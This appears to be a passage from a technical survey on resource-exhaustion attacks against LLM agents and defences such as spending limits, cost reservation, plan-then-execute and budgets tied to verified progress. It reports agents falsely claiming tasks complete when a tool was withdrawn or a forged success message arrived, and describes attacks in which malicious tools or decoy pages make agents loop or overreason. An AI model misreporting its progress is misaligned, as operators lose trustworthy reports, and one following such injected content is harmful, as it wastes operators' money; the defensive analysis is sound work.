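| 5 | 12,000 | 100 | $0.050 | $0.252 |
| Total | 32,000 | 6,200 | $0.252 | |

A normal run, with a benign tool, takes two calls and costs $0.024. The calls use 2,000 and 3,000 input tokens, and 100 output tokens each. If the host caches all the input, the attacked run costs $0.188 and the normal run costs $0.0194.

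| Calculation | Numbers | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| All input ÷ first call's input | 32,000 ÷ 2,000 | 16 |
| Attack output ÷ normal output | 6,200 ÷ 200 | 31 |
| Attack cost ÷ normal cost at list price | $0.252 ÷ $0.024 | 10.5 |
| Attack cost ÷ normal cost after caching | $0.188 ÷ $0.0194 | 9.7 |

Zhang and colleagues obtained their maximum of 14,293 by dividing all input by the first call's input. Zhou and colleagues obtained 658 by dividing output under attack by normal output. These ratios measure different things, so they can't be ranked against each other. The 16 and 31 in the table can't be ranked either, because they describe the same run.

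Both factors also depend on details that have little to do with the damage. A short opening prompt raises the input factor, and a short normal answer raises the output factor. If the final answer takes 1,000 tokens instead of 100, the output factor falls from 31 to 6.5, even though the attacker still adds 6,000 output tokens.

Even the run without an attack here has an input factor of 2.5, and one attack-free DoW-Bench session reached 208.7. In the caching test by Zhang and colleagues, attack sessions cost 16 to 37 times as much as their first prompts, but roughly as much as ordinary sessions with the same number of tool calls.

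The amount an attack adds is a steadier figure. In the invented run, the attack adds 27,000 input tokens, 6,000 output tokens and $0.228. An operator can multiply these amounts by the number of runs per day.

Averaging can also distort the factor by which an attack increases token use. Suppose an attack raises token use from 100 to 10,000 on one task and from 10,000 to 20,000 on another. The factors are 100 and 2, which average 51, but total token use increases only about threefold.

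### Designing a test

A matched baseline is a run with the same task, model, host and settings as the attacked run, but without the attack. *FlowPlan* (2026), a study of cheaper coding agents, similarly pairs its runs by task. It counts uncached input, stored input, cached input and output separately, and includes any helper-model calls.

Run order matters because one run can leave text in the provider's cache for the next. Zhang and colleagues ran 24 tasks under two spending policies and alternated which policy came first. Under a fixed limit of $0.10, agents solved 4 of 12 tasks when that policy ran first and 9 of 12 when it ran second, presumably because cached text made the second run cheaper.

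Even without an attack, repeated runs of the same task vary in cost. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* found that the most expensive of four runs generally cost about twice as much as the cheapest. *TokenCast* (2026), which ran each task 8 or 16 times, found a wide spread on all four of its benchmarks. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, the typical spread was a factor of 1.29 to 1.40 either side of the middle, which would cover about two thirds of runs if costs are log-normally distributed.

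At a spread of 1.35, chance alone can make one attacked run and one normal run differ by a factor of up to 2.3 (95% range). With ten runs of each, that factor falls to 1.3. This hardly matters for a 658-fold effect, but when Xu and colleagues tested static texts about references, the number of steps only about doubled. Measuring attacks by documents therefore takes more repetitions than measuring attacks by tools. *AgentAssay* (2026) estimates that 100 runs of each of 50 scenarios cost $25,000 to $75,000, at $5 to $15 per run. Ten runs of each would cost a tenth of that.

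A test should report the median and a high percentile as well as the maximum. The 14,293-fold session was the highest of 11 direct attacks on Mistral Large, and the median of those attacks was 4,337-fold. Maxima also tend to rise with the number of trials. DoW-Bench's highest attack cost comes from 69 priced sessions, but its highest ordinary cost comes from only nine.

The attacker's cost determines whether an attack is worth making. Li and colleagues needed 10,000 to 100,000 tokens of queries to find a ThinkTrap prompt, and the attacker then has to keep sending requests. An attacker who publishes a malicious web page has almost no further expense. If the page costs 50 cents to write and test, and each reading costs the agent's operator an extra 14 cents, the victims' losses exceed the attacker's cost by the fourth reading.

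Results depend on what the attacker controls and knows. Xu and colleagues compare their adaptive attack with two attacks that use fixed texts. In one, the attacker picks at random from ten texts. In the other, the attacker knows from earlier tests which text works best on each agent. Xu and colleagues also report the increases in steps and tokens as separate factors, which shows whether the agent took more steps or longer ones.

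An experiment's limits on output and turns can determine how much damage it measures. Li and colleagues capped output at 4,096 tokens, so a prompt that normally gets a 100-token answer could show at most a 41-fold increase. The saved records for DoW-Bench's main experiment omit the maximum number of turns, the temperature and the cache policy. Without the turn limit, a reader cannot tell how much further the session that reached a factor of 14,293 might have gone.

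Measurements of resource use should cover every run, including those in which the agent failed or avoided the attack, and should be reported with the task success rate. Otherwise an attack that often crashes the agent may appear to do little damage.

### Why correct answers hide an attack

A check on the final answer cannot distinguish an attacked run from a normal run that ends with the same answer. The malicious server built by Zhou and colleagues returns the benign tool's result unchanged after the last step, and most of the extra tokens are in tool requests that the user may never see, so the user has no reason to complain.

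In the invented run, the final answer is 100 tokens long with or without the attack, and the evidence of the attack is in calls 2 to 4. The host can find that evidence only if it records usage for each call and knows how much similar runs normally use. An attack that ruins the answer is easier to notice, but a test that checks only answers would count it as an ordinary mistake by the agent.

### What security benchmarks cover

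The best-known security benchmarks largely leave out these measures. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) compared six public benchmarks with the attacks described in 932 research papers from 2023 to 2026. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract 6,366 mentions of attacks, which they merged into 2,521 distinct attacks. They sorted these into a taxonomy of 507 attack types, including 106 that they added because they appeared in no paper in the collection, and placed the types in a grid of four targets and six techniques.

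The benchmarks cover at most 6 of the grid's 24 cells, or 4 if partial coverage does not count. None covers any cell in the service-disruption row, which contains 27 attack types, even though the collection includes 103 distinct attacks of this kind from 49 papers.

The six benchmarks test for harmful text or hijacked actions and do not record tokens, delays or costs, so adding more test cases would not close this gap. Iyer and colleagues call for a benchmark that records these for each request, together with correctness, and states the attacker's budget and the defender's capacity. Their claim that none of the six measures correctness is slightly overstated, because AgentDojo checks whether an agent completes the user's task under attack.

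Two reviewers checked a sample of 200 of the model's classifications and judged 92% correct. The researchers mapped the benchmarks by hand, so the empty row does not depend on the model, but it does depend on which benchmarks they chose. All six date from 2023 or 2024, and their designers were concerned with harmful content or hijacked agents. The audit cites results from BenchOverflow, which measures overlong output, but does not include that benchmark in the grid.

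The benchmark that Iyer and colleagues outline would also group attacks from different attacker positions. It puts OverThink, which hides decoys in retrieved pages, in the same cell as ThinkTrap, in which the attacker is the user who writes the prompt. An operator would need separate results for the two.

### Scoring a defence

A spending limit usually takes effect only after a call has exceeded it, so the score should include that call. In the invented example, a $0.10 limit stops the attacked run after the third call, at a total cost of $0.126. The run without the attack costs $0.024, so the limit doesn't affect it. But the stopped run gives the user no answer, and if the user tries again with the same tool, the two attempts cost $0.252, the same as the undefended attack, which does deliver the result.

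Two defences can stop the same attacks but let through very different shares of their cost. Zhang and colleagues tested a limit on context growth and a fixed ceiling of 20,000 tokens on six recorded attacks and 1,050 ordinary runs. Both defences stopped every attack and interrupted none of the ordinary runs. The growth limit acted after an average of 2.3 turns and let through 5.1% of the attack's cost, while the fixed ceiling acted after 4.7 turns and let through 26.1%. The comparison somewhat favours the growth limit, because the researchers had adjusted it after seeing which ordinary runs it interrupted.

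Many evaluations omit interruptions of legitimate work, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026). The survey gives the example of a defence that stops 95% of attacks but wrongly flags 40% of legitimate behaviour. If one run in 1,000 is an attack, that defence interrupts about 420 legitimate runs for every attack it stops. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would still interrupt about ten. A small test cannot rule out a 1% rate, because if a defence interrupts none of n legitimate runs, the true rate may still be as high as about 3/n, which is 1.4% for 210 runs.

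An evaluation should report the agent's task success twice, once with the defence running but no attack and once with the defence under attack. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) plots success and token use together for three attacks at increasing strengths. At the highest strength of an attack that fills the context, the defence reduced token use on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash only from about 221,000 to 189,000. Success rates generally stayed comparable under milder attacks, but a single average over all strengths would not show the strength at which the defence stops working.

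An attack's success rate is a poor measure of the resources it consumes. In the test by Zhou and colleagues, the success rate was the share of runs that looped and still solved the task. It stayed high for most models under tight caps on tokens or calls, even though the caps limited worst-case resource use, so the rate alone would make a useful cap look ineffective.

### Replayed and live tests

In a replay, the tester uses a recorded run to work out when a defence would have acted, without calling a model again. Zhang and colleagues replayed 41 attacks under three sets of limits, and the limits stopped the attack in all 123 cases. Replay suits a defence that only stops a run, because nothing changes before that point. The tester can compare many limits on identical sequences and calculate the exact resources used up to the stop. The recording doesn't show what the user or the agent would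 have done after the stop.

Replay becomes unreliable once a defence changes what the agent reads. If the host shortens the tool's second return in the invented run, the recording still contains calls 3 to 5, which the agent made in response to text it would no longer have seen. The agent might instead finish sooner, ask for the missing text or call another tool. In the experiment that removed 38.4% of tool-output tokens, the live bill rose, but a replay would have kept the old number of turns and shown a saving.

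A recorded attack can't adapt to the defence. Zhang and colleagues partly made up for this by constructing seven sequences with full knowledge of the limits, most of them designed to stay below the limit on growth. The most expensive sequence got $0.105 past a $0.10 spending limit. These sequences test the limits against evasions the researchers thought of, but they don't show whether a real agent would follow them. Real attackers can also refine their methods by trial and error, and according to the survey, defences typically do worse when a test allows this.

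Replaying an attacker's recorded messages to a live agent tests whether an old attack still works. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), a study of attacks on agents in general, replayed 62 attacks that had each succeeded against one of three models, trying each attack three times on every model. The attacks worked again in 125 of 186 trials on their original models, but in only 44 of 372 trials on the other models. Each message started a fresh session, which may explain some of the failures. A defender who tested only with recordings from another model would probably overestimate the defence.

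A live test avoids these problems but costs more and has to be repeated. The attacker should get a stated number of attempts against the defended agent before the measured runs begin, so that they have a chance to adapt to the defence.

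## Fixed limits on size, depth, calls and spending

A fixed limit refuses or ends work that exceeds a set amount, whatever caused the work, so the host doesn't have to recognise an attack. But each limit covers only one kind of growth.

| Limit on | Stops | Lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Document size | One very long page or file | Many short pages; small files that expand |
| Expanded size | Nested definitions, nested archives, values that a template repeats | Text of the permitted length, billed again on every later call |
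| Depth | Cycles and long chains of references or delegations | Wide branching at each level |
| Output per call | One overlong answer or long reasoning | More calls |
| Calls per run | Loops and chains of references | A few very expensive calls; sub-agents with their own allowance |
| Sub-agents per run | Branching delegation | One agent with a very long run |
| Time | Stalled tools, slow parsers | Many agents working in parallel |
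| Money | Further calls once the bill reaches the limit | Crashes and full memory on the operator's own server |

Limits that each look strict can together still allow a large bill. Suppose a host allows 25 calls per run, one tool return of up to 10,000 tokens after each call, and 4,000 output tokens per call. The run starts with 3,000 tokens. If an attack reaches every limit and the host keeps everything in context, the agent processes 4.275 million input tokens and writes 100,000. On Opus 5.5 without caching, this costs $19.10, about 97 times as much as the ordinary warranty run. Ten sub-agents with the same limits could cost $191, and only a spending limit restricts this total directly.

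OWASP recommends size checks, quotas, timeouts and caps on queued and total actions, but leaves the numbers to the operator. Many operators will start with their framework's defaults.

### Defaults in agent frameworks

OpenAI's Agents SDK limits the number of turns in a run, where a turn is one model call plus any resulting tool calls. According to OpenAI's *Running agents*, a run that exceeds the limit ends with an error unless the developer supplies a handler that returns a fallback answer. Tessl's *core agents*, a page in a third-party registry, lists a default of 10 turns for version 0.6.0, though later releases may have changed the default.

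The model can request several tools in one turn, and the SDK runs them all, so ten turns can include far more than ten tool calls. If one agent hands the conversation to another, the second agent continues in the same loop, and its turns count toward the same limit. Developers can also set a timeout for an individual tool.

LangGraph, a framework from the makers of LangChain, represents an agent as a graph of steps. Its default recursion limit is 25, according to LangChain's *RECURSION_LIMIT_FLOOR*, which also describes a setting that makes 25 the smallest accepted value. Where that setting applies, the software ignores a lower number and uses another setting or the default instead, so an operator who entered 10 as a precaution would not get a stricter limit.

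On LangChain's forum, nirgi asked *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, and a reply based on the source code explained that the limit of 25 counts supersteps. In one superstep, LangGraph runs every part of the graph that is ready. A simple agent that alternates between a model step and a tool step can therefore complete 12 rounds of tool calls before its final answer. Parallel branches share supersteps, so the limit does not restrict how many of them run at once.

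The same developer wanted to stop an agent before the limit because the error seemed to discard its unfinished work. LangChain's *How to return state before hitting recursion limit*, an older guide, shows how to return the last saved state instead. Legitimate graphs can need more than 25 steps. LangChain advises developers to check for an accidental cycle first and to raise the limit if the graph is just complex. Its example sets the limit to 1,000, which would leave little protection if someone copied it without also limiting cost.

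### Limits on money

A turn limit is a poor substitute for a spending limit because the cost of a turn varies widely. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) tested both kinds on an agent that keeps retrying a failed task. With a target of $0.02 per run on Claude Sonnet 4, limits of 20 steps in LangGraph, five iterations in CrewAI and four turns in AutoGen all let the agent overspend in 30 out of 30 runs. In a similar test with a target of $0.0054, turn limits let one Anthropic model spend up to 1,395% of the target.

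Two controls that did track money also overspent in every run of the first test. One was a check inside the host in the style of AgentGuard, a tool that stops an agent at a spending threshold. The other was a budget in LiteLLM, a proxy between applications and model providers. Both check the cost only after each call returns. Khan used a temperature of zero, which made the 30 runs per setting nearly identical, so they show how the controls work but provide little evidence of how often agents overspend in practice.

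The table compares these two with other controls that Khan discusses, some of which act outside the host:

| Control | What it counts | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Budget alert | Money | Sends a message; the agent keeps working |
| Host check or LiteLLM budget | Money | Stops the run after the call that crosses the limit |
| ATXP, a payment gateway | Balance in the agent's wallet | Rejects further requests when the wallet is empty |
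| OpenAI's output cap | Output tokens in one call | Ends the output but allows further calls |
| Budget action on Amazon Bedrock, a service that rents out models | Money in a session | Revokes access at the threshold |

An alert helps only if someone reads it in time. A run that spends $2 a minute costs $960 over an eight-hour night. Bedrock's budget action does stop the work, but Khan notes that it cannot give each agent in a session its own budget or cover spending with other providers. Any control that relies on billing data also cannot act until those data arrive.

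If spending is checked after each call, a single agent can exceed its budget by at most the cost of one call. The limits on input and output therefore determine how large the overspend can be. If the host allows GPT-5.6 Sol its full 128,000 output tokens, one call can exceed the budget by more than $2.56.

### Reserving money before the call

A host can avoid this overspending by reserving the highest possible cost of a call before sending it:

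reservation = input tokens × r_in + output cap × r_out

It refuses the call if the money already spent plus the amount reserved for the call would exceed the budget. After the call, it releases any reserved money the call did not use.

Reservations make the limit firm, but they also cause the host to refuse work that would have fitted within the budget. The warranty run costs $0.196 on Opus 5.5 without caching, yet with a budget of $0.20 and an output cap of 4,000 tokens, the host refuses the fourth call. The agent has spent $0.0804 by then, and the host would have to reserve another $0.1244 for a call that would cost $0.0484. The budget would have to be $0.264 to let the whole run through.

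Khan's software has to estimate the size of the input as well, and its standard method reserved a mean of 6.2 times and a median of 2.5 times the actual cost. Asking the provider for an exact token count brought this ratio close to 1 but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds per call. In a trial with an existing agent framework and a $0.05 budget, the software completed 22 of 40 small tasks and refused 18. It began refusing work after spending $0.0404, with about a fifth of the budget left.

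Across 160 runs at four temperatures, the method never exceeded the budget. The guarantee depends on correct prices and usage reports, and on an output cap that covers everything the provider bills. Khan excludes reasoning models from the guarantee because their hidden reasoning can exceed the caller's output cap.

### A budget that cannot be spent twice

Agents that run in parallel can exceed a shared budget even when each one checks it. Khan gave three sub-agents a joint budget of $0.0006 for calls that cost $0.00023 each. All three checked the balance before any had recorded its spending, so all three calls went ahead, for a total of $0.00069. This happened in all 30 trials.

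A lock solves this by letting only one sub-agent check and reserve money at a time. With a lock, none of the 30 trials exceeded the budget, but the programmer has to remember to use it everywhere. Khan's alternative represents the budget as a value in the programming language Rust that the program can use only once. Spending from the budget consumes it and returns a smaller one, and splitting it consumes the original and returns two parts. If the code copies a budget, spends it twice or uses it after splitting it, the compiler rejects the program before it runs.

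A disadvantage of splitting the budget is that each share may be too small for a sub-agent to start. When Khan divided the $0.0006 into three equal parts, each sub-agent had $0.0002 but needed to reserve $0.00031, so none could start, although one had finished with the lock. With a budget of $0.001, all three completed their calls.

The typed budget prevents bookkeeping errors, but ordinary arithmetic enforces the limit. With a single agent, a four-line Python counter worked just as well. None of the 21 projects Khan surveyed is written in Rust, so their developers would have to rewrite the budget code to adopt the typed budget, which Python cannot enforce in the same way.

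### A catalogue of overruns

Khan also collected 63 reports of agents that overspent, filed on GitHub between 2023 and 2026. The incidents were failures rather than attacks, but they show where limits were missing. One user lost about $2,150. Another spent $235 in four days because Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, got stuck in a loop while compressing its history.

The classification by cause covers 110 entries, made up of the 63 incidents and 47 related entries. In most of the related entries, maintainers acknowledge that controls are missing or users request them.

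| Main cause | Entries |
|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 |
| Missing or wrong cost information | 22 |
| Growing context | 13 |
| Growing stored data | 13 |
| No working budget feature | 12 |
| Delegation to several agents | 11 |
| Settings that the software silently dropped | 6 |
| Images and other media | 6 |

Retries also came first in the code search by Hou and colleagues, which gives the top of the table some independent support. The smaller differences mean little, because a second person who classified the same entries agreed with Khan only moderately on the causes (κ = 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement). They agreed much better on whether an entry was a confirmed incident.

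The catalogue does not measure how common overruns are, because Khan found them by searching popular projects for terms such as "runaway" and "infinite loop". In a separate sample of 20 projects chosen by popularity alone, 12 had at least one relevant report, but a single person classified the reports.

Developers often fixed a reported fault within days. Khan found no case in which anyone had prevented an overrun before a user paid for it, though a collection of reported overruns would be unlikely to include one. Some gaps were deliberate. A maintainer of smolagents, another agent framework, said the project had decided not to shorten the agent's earlier steps because this would cause silent errors. That is a fair concern, but a host can shorten text and tell the agent that it has done so.

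### Four limits enforced by the host

Zhang and colleagues combine limits on input, growth, tool calls and cost. The host checks all four before it sends a tool return to the model, so it can refuse the next call without the provider's help. They tested three settings:

| Limit | Strict | Moderate | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens per session | 20,000 | 50,000 | 200,000 |
| Input tokens per turn | 8,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
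| Growth since the previous turn, in tokens | 5,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Growth relative to the first turn's input | 2× | 3× | 10× |
| Consecutive turns with tool calls | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Tool calls per turn | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Tool calls per session | 10 | 15 | 30 |
| Cost per session | $0.05 | $0.10 | $0.50 |

The growth rule compares each turn's input with that of the turn before. If pₜ is the input of turn t, the growth is Δpₜ = pₜ − pₜ₋₁. At the moderate setting, the host stops the run if

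Δpₜ > 10,000, or (Δpₜ / p₁ > 3 and Δpₜ > 2,000)

The first condition catches a very long return. The second catches a return that is long for this session. Its minimum of 2,000 tokens prevents an alarm when a tiny prompt grows but is still short. In the following invented trace, a tool returns two short results and then a longer one.

| Turn | Input tokens | Growth | Growth ÷ first input | Result |
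|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | – | – | Passes |
| 2 | 1,800 | 800 | 0.8 | Passes |
| 3 | 2,900 | 1,100 | 1.1 | Passes |
| 4 | 7,400 | 4,500 | 4.5 | Stopped |

The fourth turn is well below 10,000 tokens of growth, so only the second condition stops it.

The rule can also stop ordinary work. The warranty run passes because each page adds 2,700 tokens to a first input of 3,000. If the same agent had a first input of 800 tokens, the first average web page would end the run. A large documentation page of 25,000 tokens would end it regardless of the size of the first input.

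The moderate cost limit doesn't suit the warranty run either. On Opus 5.5 without caching, the run has cost $0.129 after four calls, so the host refuses the fifth, in which the agent would have written the comparison. With caching, the same run finishes at about $0.10. Zhang and colleagues advise operators to base limits on their own budgets and tasks instead of copying these values.

### How the limits performed

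In the replay of 41 recorded attacks, the limits stopped every attack at all three settings. This count excludes attacks that ended after a single call, because there was nothing left to stop.

The growth rule contributed most to stopping the attacks early. Zhang and colleagues took one recording of each of the six attack types and switched off the limits one at a time. Without the growth rule, the remaining limits still stopped all six attacks, but they stopped five of them two to four turns later, when the attack had cost 4.2 to 14.7 times as much. The sixth, which sends the agent back and forth between several tools, had cost $0.128 when it was stopped, with or without the rule. Switching off any other limit changed nothing in these recordings, so they provide little evidence about how well the limits on input, calls and cost work by themselves.

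The attacks also began with very short prompts, so growth relative to the first turn is unusually easy to detect. An agent that starts with thousands of tokens of instructions would need a different ratio. Zhang and colleagues combine several thresholds because attackers can adapt to any single one.

In live sessions, the limits also stopped 23 of 25 attacks before the next model call, and a provider's own size limit stopped the other two. In a separate test through MCP, they blocked all ten attack sessions and let all 20 harmless four-step tasks finish. The checks took only a few millionths of a second.

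False alarms were rare in short tasks. The moderate growth rule stopped 2 of 1,050 harmless runs, both of which had a very short first prompt. However, the runs covered only 210 scenarios, each repeated on five models, and averaged just over three turns. They also tested only the growth rule.

The call limit is a serious problem for longer tasks. Zhang and colleagues applied the moderate limit of five consecutive turns with tool calls to 60 completed workflows of 8 to 12 steps, and it would have interrupted all 60 at the sixth turn. Attacks that keep an agent busy and legitimate long tasks both need many turns, so counting turns cannot distinguish them. If each step took a turn, the ten-turn default that Tessl lists for OpenAI's SDK would also be too low for the longest of these workflows.

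Zhang and colleagues then let an agent continue past five turns as long as its context grew slowly. This removed all 60 interruptions, and the four limits together still stopped all 41 attacks. But the $0.10 cost limit now ended seven of the workflows, so allowing more turns also requires a higher cost limit.

### Fixing the plan in advance

A host can also prevent untrusted text from adding calls. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a pattern called plan-then-execute, in which the model writes a fixed list of tool calls from the user's request before it sees any outside text. The host then makes only those calls, whatever the tools return. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) also recommends checking the plan against security rules and then running it in a separate environment.

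In one example, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to the user's boss. The plan has two calls, one to read the calendar and one to email the result to a fixed address. Text in a calendar entry can change what the email contains, but it cannot add a recipient or make the assistant read other files.

The plan fixes the number of tool calls, so a page cannot make the agent open more pages, a tool's output cannot trigger another call to it, and two tools cannot keep sending the agent back and forth. The text can still be long, and a decoy problem in it can make the model reason for thousands of tokens, so the host also needs limits on input and output.

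Beurer-Kellner and colleagues designed the pattern to protect data and actions, and did not measure its cost. A related pattern from the same work, in which the host gives each document to a separate model call without tools, may save more money. Each call returns only a restricted answer, such as whether the file is an invoice. The operator then pays for each document once, and a long document can't make the calls for the others more expensive.

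In a third pattern, the model writes a program in advance instead of the list. If the program loops over search results, an attacker who can add results can again increase the number of calls, so the loop needs a limit.

Planning in advance makes the agent less flexible. In the warranty example, the plan would contain four page requests and a comparison. If one page refers to a list of exclusions on another, the agent can't open the list, and the comparison may be wrong. The agent could make a new plan after reading the first pages, but those pages could influence the new plan. Each revision would also add calls, so a host that allows revisions has to limit them.

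Beurer-Kellner and colleagues openly accept this loss, since they designed their patterns to prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks. They apply plan-then-execute to three of their ten case studies: a file assistant, a database agent, and an email and calendar assistant. They do not choose it for a software-engineering agent, whose next step usually depends on what it has just read. The pattern suits routine tasks whose steps are known in advance, which make up most of the work of many business agents.

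### How often limits are missing

Few public MCP servers have built-in limits. Zhang and colleagues searched the code of 3,830 repositories with MCP servers or connection software for words and patterns that suggest limits on tokens, request rates, calls or cost. They found at least one of these four kinds of limit in 71 repositories, or 1.9%. Of these, 67 had one kind, four had two or three, and none had all four. The researchers also checked 20 positive and 20 negative cases by hand and reached the same result as the automated search for all 40.

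The search covered tool servers, so it does not show that 98% of agents run without limits. The host assembles the model's input and decides whether to make another call, so it may impose limits that no server's code contains. Zhang and colleagues argue that the decision to make another call belongs to the host. Limits in a server protect an operator mainly against mistakes in non-malicious tools. The developer of a malicious tool would leave them out, so a host should not rely on its tools to limit their own use of resources.

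### When the attacker uses up the allowance

The main objection to budgets is that they protect the operator's money but not the user's task, because an attacker can make the agent spend its budget before it finishes. Fixed budgets can also stop a task early when there is no attacker. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, a $0.10 limit interrupted 9 of 24 harmless workflows.

How much an attacker gains depends on who shares the budget. Suppose an operator makes 10,000 warranty runs a day, with a daily limit of $3,000 and no limit per run. The runs normally cost $1,960 a day in total. If one run in ten reads the 125,000-token paper instead of the first supplier's page, the average run costs $0.39, and the money runs out after about 7,650 runs. About 2,350 users then get no answer, including roughly 2,100 whose runs would not have read the paper.

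If the host limits each run to $0.30 and reserves money before each call, it refuses the call that contains the paper, and each attacked run ends after spending 1.6 cents. The day costs about $1,780, and the other 9,000 users get their comparisons. The attacker can still stop runs that include the paper but can no longer affect other users' runs.

A limit on document size works better still, because the host can reject an oversized document and continue the run. A user comparing four suppliers, for example, gets a comparison of three and a note that the fourth supplier's page was too long. That supplier could have withheld its warranty terms anyway, so the attacker gains almost nothing. Where possible, a host should set its limits so that it drops a document before it ends a run, and ends a run before it shuts down the service.

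This works less well for loops, because each call may be cheap and no single document is responsible. The host can give each tool its own share of the budget and disable any tool that uses up its share, so the agent can continue with the others. A task that depends on a disabled tool will still fail. Zhang and colleagues also tested releasing more money as the agent completes verified steps.

The host can also reserve enough money for a final call without tools. In the warranty run, this call costs less than seven cents. If the host reserves that amount from the start and caps the answer at 600 tokens, an agent that reaches the limit can still report what it has found and which pages it did not read.

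## Budgets tied to verified progress

A fixed budget stops an agent that is one step from finishing a long task as well as one that is stuck in a loop. If the host can verify how far the task has progressed, it can extend the first agent's budget and refuse to extend the second's.

### Releasing money at milestones

Zhang and colleagues tested a rule of this kind. Each run starts with a limit of $0.10. The host raises it to $0.13 after verifying seven of the task's ten milestones, and to $0.16 after verifying all ten, which presumably leaves money for the final answer. The milestones have a fixed order, and no statement by the model or a tool can raise the limit.

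The test covered 24 harmless workflows on a single model, Mistral Small 4, with the researchers' other three limits switched off. Agents solved 22 workflows under the progress rule and 13 under a fixed limit of $0.10. The average session cost 11.3 cents under the progress rule and 9.9 cents under the fixed limit. But the progress rule cost less per solved workflow, at 12.3 cents against 18.3, because the operator also pays for runs that the fixed limit ends without an answer.

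Part of the gap comes from the order of the runs, which affected results under the fixed limit but not under the progress rule. In the runs that came second, the agent solved 11 of 12 workflows under the progress rule and 9 under the fixed limit. In a smaller test with GPT-OSS-120B, 9 of 12 workflows finished under the progress rule, and 7 finished when the same actions were replayed under a fixed $0.10 limit.

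Zhang and colleagues did not compare the rule with a fixed limit of $0.16, which would presumably have let the same workflows finish. Under the rule, an attacker who stalls the agent before the seventh milestone can spend about $0.10, plus any overshoot on the last call, instead of $0.16. Stalling it after the seventh raises that to $0.13. The saving is a few cents per run here, but it grows with the gap between the starting limit and the highest one. If long tasks need up to $2, a run that stalls at $0.10 costs a twentieth of what a fixed $2 limit would allow.

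### Why the agent's own report is not enough

Asking the agent to report its progress would be much simpler than verifying milestones. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, tested such reports on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers. The agent had to end each message to the customer with a tag for the current stage of the task, and the researchers compared the tag with the actual state of the test environment.

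On telecom tasks, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 named the right stage at more than 90% of checkpoints before they acted and at 87% to 89% after they finished, but at only 6% to 12% while they were working. By contrast, once the researchers removed formatting that their strict test rejected, GPT-6 Astra was right at every checkpoint during the work but at only 48% after it finished.

Most wrong reports during the work named a stage that the agent had already left, so a host that relied on them would cut off agents that were making progress. In the models that did worst during the work, another 10% to 18% of the wrong reports claimed that the task was complete, which would release money too early.

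Outside conditions can also change what an agent reports about its progress. In scripted conversations, Wang and colleagues withdrew a tool that the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. False claims of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine models, although the task had not progressed. A malicious tool could create similar conditions by reporting that it is unavailable, though the study did not test an attack.

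A tool's report isn't a safe measure of progress either. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes a run in which Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received a forged success message and declared the task finished without checking the order. Across the paper's manipulated runs, four of six text-based agents declared completion at least 99% of the time, and 54% to 85% of those runs had failed.

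Even an honest agent may waste a larger budget if it is told the budget's size. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) found that search agents with a stated budget tended to answer when the budget was about to run out. With twice the budget, they answered at the sixteenth action instead of the eighth and made about twice as many calls to a failing source, but did not succeed more often.

### One grant per subtask

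In *Bounded Autonomy*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues apply verification to every part of a run. Before the agent starts, the host builds a graph of subtasks from templates for the kinds of task it supports. A refund, for example, might involve finding the order, confirming the customer's eligibility and issuing the payment. The graph specifies which subtasks must come first, which tools the agent may use for each, and how the host will test for completion. The agent cannot see these tests. It can plan freely within a subtask but cannot add new ones, so text in a document cannot introduce extra subtasks that would use the budget.

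When the agent ends a subtask, the host looks up the result in the company's own database. If the result is correct and the agent has caused no forbidden side effects, the host issues a certificate for this run, which lets the agent start the subtasks that depend on this one. The check needs no model call, and the word "completed" in a tool return does not affect it. The host then replaces the conversation from the finished subtask with a short list of facts that it compiles by fixed rules, so injected padding does not carry over to the next subtask.

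Each subtask receives one grant of tokens. Retrying it, restarting it or giving it a new name brings no more. The grant has to be larger than the subtask's expected use because the host reserves the highest possible cost of each call in advance. The tokens a subtask needs at the start are

Y = max over all calls j of (c₁ + … + cⱼ₋₁ + qⱼ)

where c is the number of tokens a call actually uses and q is its reservation, meaning its input, a small margin and the full output cap. Suppose a subtask makes three calls with inputs of 4,000, 5,000 and 6,000 tokens, writes 500 tokens each time and has an output cap of 16,000. Ignoring the margin, it uses 16,500 tokens in total. Before the third call, however, it has used 10,000 and must reserve 22,000, so it needs a grant of 32,000.

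The host estimates this need from harmless runs with the same model and kind of task. It starts from the 95th percentile of the training tasks, corrects it using held-out tasks, and adds 2%. Chen and colleagues do not claim that the estimate will cover a given share of new tasks. The host will interrupt harmless tasks if the estimate is too low, and an attacker can waste more resources if it is too high.

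### Why total use stays below the cap

The host records every token in a ledger with five parts:

H = S + P + A_subtask + A_ordinary + A_recovery

H is the token cap for the whole run, S is the number of tokens finished calls have used, and P is the number the host has reserved for calls in progress. The other three quantities are the unspent tokens in the subtasks' accounts, in the ordinary pool that supplies new grants, and in a separate pool for recovery.

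S and P start at zero, and the host then only moves tokens from one part to another. A grant moves them from the ordinary pool to a subtask's account. Before a call, the host moves the reservation q from that account to P, or refuses the call if the account holds less than q. After the call, it moves the actual use c from P to S and returns the remaining q − c to the account. Because c is never larger than q, no part can become negative, so S can never exceed H. This also holds for parallel calls, since the host completes each reservation before allowing another on the same balance.

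*BOSS* (2026) uses the same check with a single account for models that generate several candidate answers. If the connection breaks during a call, the provider may or may not have processed the request, and returning the reservation too early could push the true total over the cap. Bounded Autonomy therefore keeps the tokens in P until the host has determined whether the request was processed. *Agent libOS* (2026) charges the maximum if no better measurement is available.

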